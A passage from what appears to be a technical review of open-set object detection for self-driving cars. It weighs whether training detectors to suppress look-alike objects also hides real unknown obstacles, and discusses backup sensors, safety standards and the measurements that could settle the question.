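The last row uses the version of FMap with compressed features. The researchers describe the benefit of combining the filters as remarkable, but recall rises by only 1 to 2 points. Letting either filter reject a box removes 44 false labels but lowers mAP by 15 points. Requiring both to agree protects known objects but more than doubles false labels, partly because of the lower confidence threshold. These combinations offer a useful choice between types of error, but none improves every column.

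Detectors trained to find unknown objects can find more of them. On the images with only unknown objects, UnSniffer, the method published with the benchmark, finds 53.5% of the objects, and 43.3% of its "unknown" reports are correct. ORE, an early open-world detector, finds 78.2%, but only 15.3% of its "unknown" reports are correct. Both methods use Faster R-CNN, so the comparison with YOLOv8 also reflects the difference between the underlying detectors.

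With the MSP filter, the system reports nothing for most unknown objects in the mixed images. Its recall of 15.3% means that it found about 407 of the 2,658. It gave another 123 a known class, which leaves about 80% with no box. The paper's formula for recall, read literally, counts only mislabelled objects as missed. If recall was calculated that way, the system found only about 22 unknown objects and gave no box to an even larger share.

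### Leaving unknown objects to other sensors

The best argument for suppression is that if an ordinary detector already ignores most unknown objects, a car needs another way to find them, with or without look-alike training. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, can detect a horse without classifying it. Free-space estimation marks the part of the road that is clear to drive on, so anything solid should appear as a gap. The camera's detector could then be limited to the known classes, and fewer hallucinations would make its detections more reliable.

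The earlier calculation changes considerably with such a backup. If another sensor catches a share s of the obstacles that the detector ignores, suppression helps when

(1 − q)B > q(1 − s)M.

If M is still 50 times B and s is 99%, up to two thirds of the removed boxes could lie on real obstacles. If s is 50%, the limit drops to just under 4%. The backup therefore has to be very good at finding the particular objects the camera no longer reports.

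A second network that uses the same camera may not catch unknown objects reliably. Schmarje and colleagues show example images from YOLOPX, a network that marks the drivable area. It sometimes leaves a gap for a ball or a giraffe, but not consistently, even for the same kind of ball. A few images cannot establish a failure rate, but they show that an estimate of the drivable area can overlook unknown objects too.

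Another sensor can also check the detector's boxes. UNCOVER does this with a depth map, which gives the distance to each point in the image. In a box that contains only flat road, distance changes steadily from bottom to top, while the front of an upright object is all at nearly the same distance. The check keeps a box if at least 30% of its pixels show little change in depth, so it should reject a shadow and keep a horse, whereas look-alike training could suppress both. It also keeps distant boxes, because the depth map is too coarse to test them.

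In the main results, this check reduced false alarms on the road surface by 23% on Cityscapes and 25% on Fishyscapes without reducing recall. The benefit depends on the depth map. With a different source of depth, recall on Fishyscapes fell from 58.6% to 49.2% and false alarms did not fall. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the better results used depth from two cameras or from a network that estimates it from one.

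Safety standards also cover the whole vehicle function. ISO 21448 addresses hazards that can arise without a component failure, for example when a system misinterprets a scene and brakes needlessly or misses a horse. The standard does not set a universal limit for either error, so the manufacturer has to justify the remaining risk. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI components in road vehicles. A manufacturer that uses look-alike training would need evidence that the rest of the car detects the objects its camera system has been trained to ignore.

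### Which measurements would settle the question?

The most important measurement is the share of labelled unknown objects that receive a box with any label, compared before and after look-alike training at equal recall for known objects. The hallucination counts of Wu and colleagues do not give this share, because they are counts of boxes rather than objects.

If the share fell from 20% to 18% while hallucinations fell by 80%, the training would mostly have removed duplicates and boxes on background, which is what driving requires. If the share instead fell to 4%, the training would have removed most of the detector's warnings about real objects. For driving, the test should also record whether each object is in the car's path, since a cow in a field matters less than one on the road.

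If the filter relabels rejected boxes as "unknown", the test should also report unknown recall and normalised open-set error, as Montoya and colleagues recommend. The public M-Hood models for PASCAL-VOC could be tested on the benchmark from *Unknown Sniffer for Object Detection*, which uses the same 20 known classes. *Drive-SynOOD-OD* would allow a similar test of the driving detector.

A further experiment could test the choice of label directly by training two copies of the same detector on the same photographs, one with the look-alikes labelled as background and the other with them labelled as "unknown". The look-alikes could come from Objects365, one of the sources Wu and colleagues used, which already has boxes around its objects. If both copies detected real pedestrians equally well and produced equally few false ones, the copy that also reports unknown objects, such as a horse, would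 be the better choice for a car.
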